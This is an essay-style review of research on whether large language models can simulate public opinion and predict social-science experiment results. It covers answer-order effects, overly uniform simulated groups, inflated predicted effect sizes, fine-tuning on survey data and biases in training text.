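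Suppose a model picks option A 70% of the time regardless of its content. If A is "yes", the model appears to predict that 70% of people would say yes. Swapping the options changes the figure to 30%, and averaging the two orders gives 50%, because the content had no effect on the model's choice. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over every possible order, the base models' answers became almost evenly spread over the options, so their apparent opinions had come mostly from the labels.

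Those models are now old, but small models still have the problem. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a test of Phi-3-mini, which has under four billion weights, with the answer scale reversed in half the samples. The average answer differed by about 0.20 between the two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1. This model favoured options later in the list, so no single correction would work for every model. The paper suggests that the model's size may be one reason. Asking in both orders takes little extra work, and a survey simulation is hard to trust without it.

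### Groups that don't add up

An order effect is at least easy to detect. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, looked for a less obvious fault. In a real survey, the answers of all women are the weighted average of the answers of smaller groups of women:

$$P(a \mid \text{women}) = \sum_g w_g \, P(a \mid \text{women in group } g)$$

Here $a$ is an answer and $w_g$ is the share of women who belong to group $g$. The equation holds in a real population because both sides describe the same women. A model answers separately for "a woman" and for "a Catholic woman with a degree", so its answers need not satisfy the equation. Li and colleagues use the term structural consistency for answers that do.

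One study tested GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 3.1 on two questions from a 2020 American election survey, one about abortion and one about unauthorised immigrants. It described 395 kinds of people by sex, race, education and religion, and recorded the probabilities the models gave to each answer.

When the description included no more than sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. Once Li and colleagues added religion and combined the groups again, its most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In the survey, about 50% of people chose the first answer and 23% the second, so the more detailed simulation was less accurate. GPT-4 may have treated any mention of religion as a sign of strict views, but the test can't confirm this.

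The models also made each group too uniform. Li and colleagues counted the groups in which more than 95% of the probability went to one answer. On abortion, 40% of groups in the real survey were this uniform, compared with 80% of GPT-4's. On immigration, 30% of real groups were, compared with nearly all of GPT-4's.

The real contrast is probably larger. The survey had 6,475 respondents, an average of about 16 per group, and more than three-quarters of them were non-Hispanic white. So many of the other groups must have had only one or two members, and a group with one member is always unanimous. A bigger survey would have found more disagreement inside these groups, while GPT-4's figures would have stayed the same.

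Language models can also give uniform answers outside politics. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the opponent gets 20 extra. People choose a wide range of numbers, with a median of 17, but the models tested nearly always chose 19 or 20.

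### Why the majority answer wins

Li and colleagues think the models are uniform because training rewards correct guesses. Suppose a proportion $p$ of a group agrees with a statement, and a model answers "agree" with probability $q$. The chance that it matches a randomly chosen member is:

$$r = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

If 60% of the group agrees, a model that agrees 60% of the time will match 52% of people, while a model that always agrees will match 60%. So a model matches the most individuals by giving the majority answer every time, which makes the group look unanimous.

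This also affects how researchers should measure accuracy. Li and colleagues used this matching rate, and on abortion GPT-4 scored 0.49 after weighting for group size. A model that knew the survey's proportions perfectly and sampled its answers from them would have scored only 0.44, while one that always gave each group's most common answer would have scored 0.56.

The explanation doesn't fit how base models are trained, because a model minimises cross-entropy by reproducing the proportions. It works better for post-training, which often rewards single replies. All four models that Li and colleagues tested were post-trained.

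Li and colleagues' results also concern the answers the models gave in character. Meister and colleagues found with GPT-4 that a model's token probabilities can be much less accurate than the percentages it states when asked. Li and colleagues' test therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was unaware of the disagreement within these groups.

More information about each person can help. Anthis and colleagues report an experiment by Park and colleagues that simulated 1,052 Americans using transcripts of long interviews. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For someone who repeats 80% of their answers, a simulation would get about 68% right. But the interviews gave the model information about each person, so the result shows more about how well the model uses evidence than about what it already knew. *AI agents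 not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) also reports on a newer study in which such "digital twins" did not replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

### Predicting experiments

A model can know what people think now without knowing what would change their minds. In a randomised experiment that tests a message, the average treatment effect is the difference in average answers between people who received the message and people who didn't. A model can predict this effect by simulating both groups.

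In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each condition. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as that of human forecasters.

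After an adjustment for measurement error, the correlation was 0.91. The adjustment is necessary because even a large experiment only estimates an effect, so a forecaster who knew the true effects would not match the measured ones exactly. The standard correction is:

$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{r_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

$\rho$ is the share of the variation in the measured effects that comes from real differences rather than chance. The adjustment from 0.85 to 0.91 implies that $\rho$ is about 0.87. The adjusted figure estimates how well the predictions would match experiments with unlimited participants.

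The share of variation predicted is the square of the correlation, so GPT-4 predicted about 83% of the variation in the effects after the adjustment and 72% before it. Anthis and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as 91% of the variation.

To check whether GPT-4 was recalling results from its training data, Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at studies that were unpublished and couldn't have been in that data. The correlation for these studies was 0.90, which is good evidence against memorisation. GPT-4 could still have drawn on similar experiments in its training data, but human experts also use similar experiments to predict the result of a new one.

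### The right order and the wrong size

A revised version of the study has since appeared in *Nature*. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and reports that the predictions again correlated strongly with the results. The correlation remained strong for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training ended, and for predictions from prominent open models.

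But the predicted effects were systematically too large. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, estimates that they were about twice the real size. This kind of error doesn't show up in a correlation. If three messages really raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Such a model is useful for choosing the best message, but not for deciding whether any of them is worth paying for. La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) points out that doubling the size of a change in opinion makes a forecast worthless when a few votes decide a parliamentary seat.

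Uniform personas may contribute to this. Suppose a message moves support in some group from 45% to 55%. If every persona gives its group's majority answer, simulated support jumps from 0% to 100%. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because human forecasters overestimate effects as well, according to the German newspaper taz, in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*

The predictions were less accurate for a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of experts. According to taz, these studies included field experiments, which take place in people's ordinary lives. The original 70 were survey experiments, where the outcome is a questionnaire answer. It may be easier for a system trained on text to predict what people will write after reading a message than what they will do a month later.

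Bickley also notes that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate in the study for white and Republican participants than for others, and that combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. The second result suggests that people and GPT-4 make partly different mistakes.

Results from other tests are mixed. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for a group of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous OpenAI model. Testing only GPT-3.5 would have suggested that language models could not predict these effects.

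In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Hu and Lu asked models to choose the outcomes of published field experiments. Two later summaries put GPT-4's accuracy at about 78%, though one counts 319 experiments and the other 276. One of them, *Simulating Public Opinion*, adds that GPT-4 did worse on studies about gender or outside Western countries. The 78% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess, such as "the intervention helps", would be right, which might be often because researchers tend to test things they expect to work.

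The other summary, *The AI interviewer*, also describes an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is an overall difference, such as a letter that makes people give more to charity. An interaction is a difference between differences, such as a letter that makes young people give more but not older people. Interactions are harder to detect in human experiments too, so part of the gap may come from unreliable original results. But a correct account of how a society responds to something must include who responds differently.

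A researcher can use a model's predictions safely without settling how much it knows. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast attempts to make simulated people interchangeable with real ones and methods that correct the simulation with human data. A simple correction is:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{m}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{y}_{\text{sub}} - \bar{m}_{\text{sub}})$$

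Here $\bar{m}_{\text{all}}$ is the model's predicted effect for everyone, and the brackets contain the measured effect minus the predicted effect in a smaller group of real participants. If the model predicts an effect of 4 points for everyone and 4.2 points for the smaller group, where the measured effect is 2, the estimate is 4 + (2 − 4.2) = 1.8. If the smaller group is chosen at random, the estimate is right on average even when the model's predictions are nonsense, though nonsense predictions add noise. An accurate corrected estimate is therefore not evidence that the model's predictions contain any information about the real effect.

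### Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or add it?

Developers can also train a model on the results of experiments. Anthis and colleagues report that Binz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on data from 160 experiments on people, and that the trained model predicted behaviour better than existing psychological models. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) describes models trained on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, the best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's.

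The original model may already have had the knowledge and learned during training to answer as a survey respondent instead of as an assistant. Or it may have learned something new from the 2.9 million responses. Testing on unseen studies rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because many patterns hold across experiments. For example, most messages have small effects, and people avoid the ends of a scale. A model that knew nothing about people could learn both patterns from the training data.

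Three controls would help distinguish what the model already knew from what the training taught it. Researchers could train on 1,000 responses, then 10,000 and so on. If most of the improvement came from the first 1,000, the training would probably have changed how the model answers more than what it knows, because so few responses contain little information about society. Researchers could also give the same training to a network with random weights, as they do to check probes. Finally, they could train only on American data and test on Japanese attitudes to Japanese institutions. Any improvement beyond what the general lessons explain would have to draw on something the model already contained.

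Fine-tuning produces a different model. The new model's success is evidence that the original contained useful information, but it doesn't show how the original would have answered.

### Which attitudes go together

Suppose 50% of people support a carbon tax and 50% support new wind farms. The supporters could be the same people, or the two groups could have no members in common. The percentages are the same in both cases, so a model could match the distribution of opinion on every issue and still misrepresent how a society divides into camps.

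Correlation is the usual measure of how the answers to two questions are related. It is 1 if they always rise and fall together, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if they are exact opposites. The number of correlations grows quickly with the number of questions. A survey of 100 questions has 100 distributions of answers but 4,950 pairs of questions, and a full description of the answers would also cover combinations of three or more questions.

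In 2025, Ana Ma and Derek Powell compared GPT-4o with people's answers to statements on a wide range of topics. GPT-4o reproduced the correlations between pairs of attitudes, and could predict a person's attitude to one statement from their attitudes to others. It did better when the statements were similar, but its predictions were still useful when the statements were about unrelated subjects. Those predictions require something like knowledge of who tends to hold which views, because the wording of a statement about a carbon tax doesn't imply an opinion about prisons.

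A stronger check uses questions that nobody has answered yet. TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* reports a test in which GPT-4 estimated the average answers to personality questions, and the correlations between questions, before any of the roughly 600 participants had answered. The materials included a Bosch oven manual, from which GPT-4 invented personality traits. The answers can't have been in the training data, although the model could still rely on similar wording to estimate which answers would correlate.

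Models seem to exaggerate how closely people's traits are related. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which the correlations between personality traits, both positive and negative, were much larger in language models than in people. Real people don't always fit the pattern. Some outgoing people are anxious, and some conservatives want a carbon tax. Li and colleagues describe earlier work on simulated survey answers in which the average opinions looked reasonable, but the links between people's characteristics and their opinions often differed from the real ones and sometimes had the opposite sign.

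There is also a check that needs no human data, like Li and colleagues' check on groups. Correlations between three attitudes, A, B and C, constrain one another:

$$r_{AC} \ge r_{AB}\, r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}$$

If a model estimates a correlation of 0.9 between A and B, and the same between B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. If the model gives 0.3, no population could match all three estimates, so the model isn't deriving them from a single description of the population. Estimates that are consistent in this way could still be false.

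### A compressed record of culture

Ted Underwood, a literary scholar, suggested in 2021 that large language models are better understood as models of culture than as models of an individual mind. In 2024 the psychologist Nicholas Buttrick proposed studying them as compression algorithms for human culture. The comparison is quite literal, because a program can use a model's probabilities to store a text $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. If the model predicts a society's writing well, the program can store that writing in little space. To predict it that well, the model has to use the regularities in the writing, including which opinions tend to appear together.

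On this view, it is less surprising that a model describes a population better than it imitates one person. It also suggests that researchers could use models to study the ideas of the people who wrote the training texts.

But those people are unrepresentative. Li and colleagues point out that not everyone has an equal chance to publish their opinions or have others repeat them. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that models over-represent the views of people who are wealthy, young and politically liberal. GPTKB lists 119,000 people as American, 7,000 as Indian and 3,000 as Chinese, although India and China each have about four times as many people as the United States. Wikidata, a large volunteer-maintained database, has a similar bias, but Hu and colleagues consider GPTKB's stronger.

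Texts also misrepresent the lives of the people who write them. People are more likely to write about the day they were robbed than about a day they went to work as usual, so someone who counted events in diaries and newspapers would overestimate crime.

The texts come from many periods, too. Anthis and colleagues give the example of American pharmacists, who used to be mostly men but are now about 60% women. A model that relied on most of what people have written about pharmacists would be out of date. Post-training can cause the opposite mistake. About 90% of the chief executives of the largest American companies are men, and a model trained to avoid stereotypes might put the figure at half.

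GPTKB shows that even measuring such a bias can be hard. Its entries record a person's gender as female 15,000 times and as male 8,000 times. But when Hu and colleagues guessed people's gender from their first names, 47% were male and 37% female. The model may mention gender more often when the person is a woman, in which case the first count doesn't show how many women and men are in the database.

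A model can learn accurate facts about society from a biased collection of texts, because the collection also includes census tables, opinion polls and articles about who is missing from the internet. A model could use these to give the right percentage for a group that hardly ever writes online, much as a historian can estimate how many medieval peasants there were without reading anything by a peasant. Whether a particular model does so has to be checked separately for each group, and the errors on non-Western field experiments suggest that models often fail.

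### What an inventory would need

Each of these tests used questions that somebody had already answered or was about to answer. Researchers can check a model's knowledge of American opinion because American polling is extensive, but they can't easily check what it knows about a town with no newspaper or a custom that no social scientist has studied. A high score on checkable questions doesn't show that the model would do as well on these subjects, because people have also written the most about the subjects they have measured. This gap matters especially to anyone who wants to use a model to discover something new about society.

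Adding more questions helps less than one might expect. Li and colleagues' four characteristics define 720 possible groups, so a table of each group's answers to 1,000 survey questions would need 720,000 distributions. A table of how answers to each pair of questions are related within each group would need about 360 million entries. Neither table would include any interventions or other countries.

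An adequate inventory would have to be a sample with known limits. It would first specify a population, a place and a date, since "what people think about immigration" has no answer without them. Its questions would come from a source independent of the researcher's interests and the model's suggestions. Institutions could be drawn at random from official registers of towns, schools and companies, but customs are much harder to sample because no register of them exists.

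The researcher would need to ask each question with several wordings and answer orders, and use more than one method. They could ask the model for percentages, have it simulate individuals, and train probes on its activations, which may detect knowledge that never appears in its answers. The results from each method should be reported separately. If the stated percentage is right and the simulated people are wrong, averaging the two would hide that the model can state the figure but not reproduce it in simulation.

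The answers would then have to pass the checks on groups and correlations, and people would verify a random selection of them. As with samples from a model, checking about 2,050 entries would be enough to estimate overall accuracy to within 3 percentage points. For opinions and effects, the human data should be newer than the model's training data. A record of the model's confident mistakes would be as useful as a list of what it got right.

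For facts, two crawls could give some idea of what is missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If two crawls from different starting points find $n_1$ and $n_2$ entities, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one crawl finds 3 million entities, the other finds 2 million and 1.5 million are in both, the estimated total is 4 million, and the two crawls together have found 3.5 million of them. The formula assumes that finding an entity in one crawl doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Famous entities turn up in nearly every crawl, so the true total would probably be higher than 4 million. The estimate would also leave out anything the model mentions only after a user names it.
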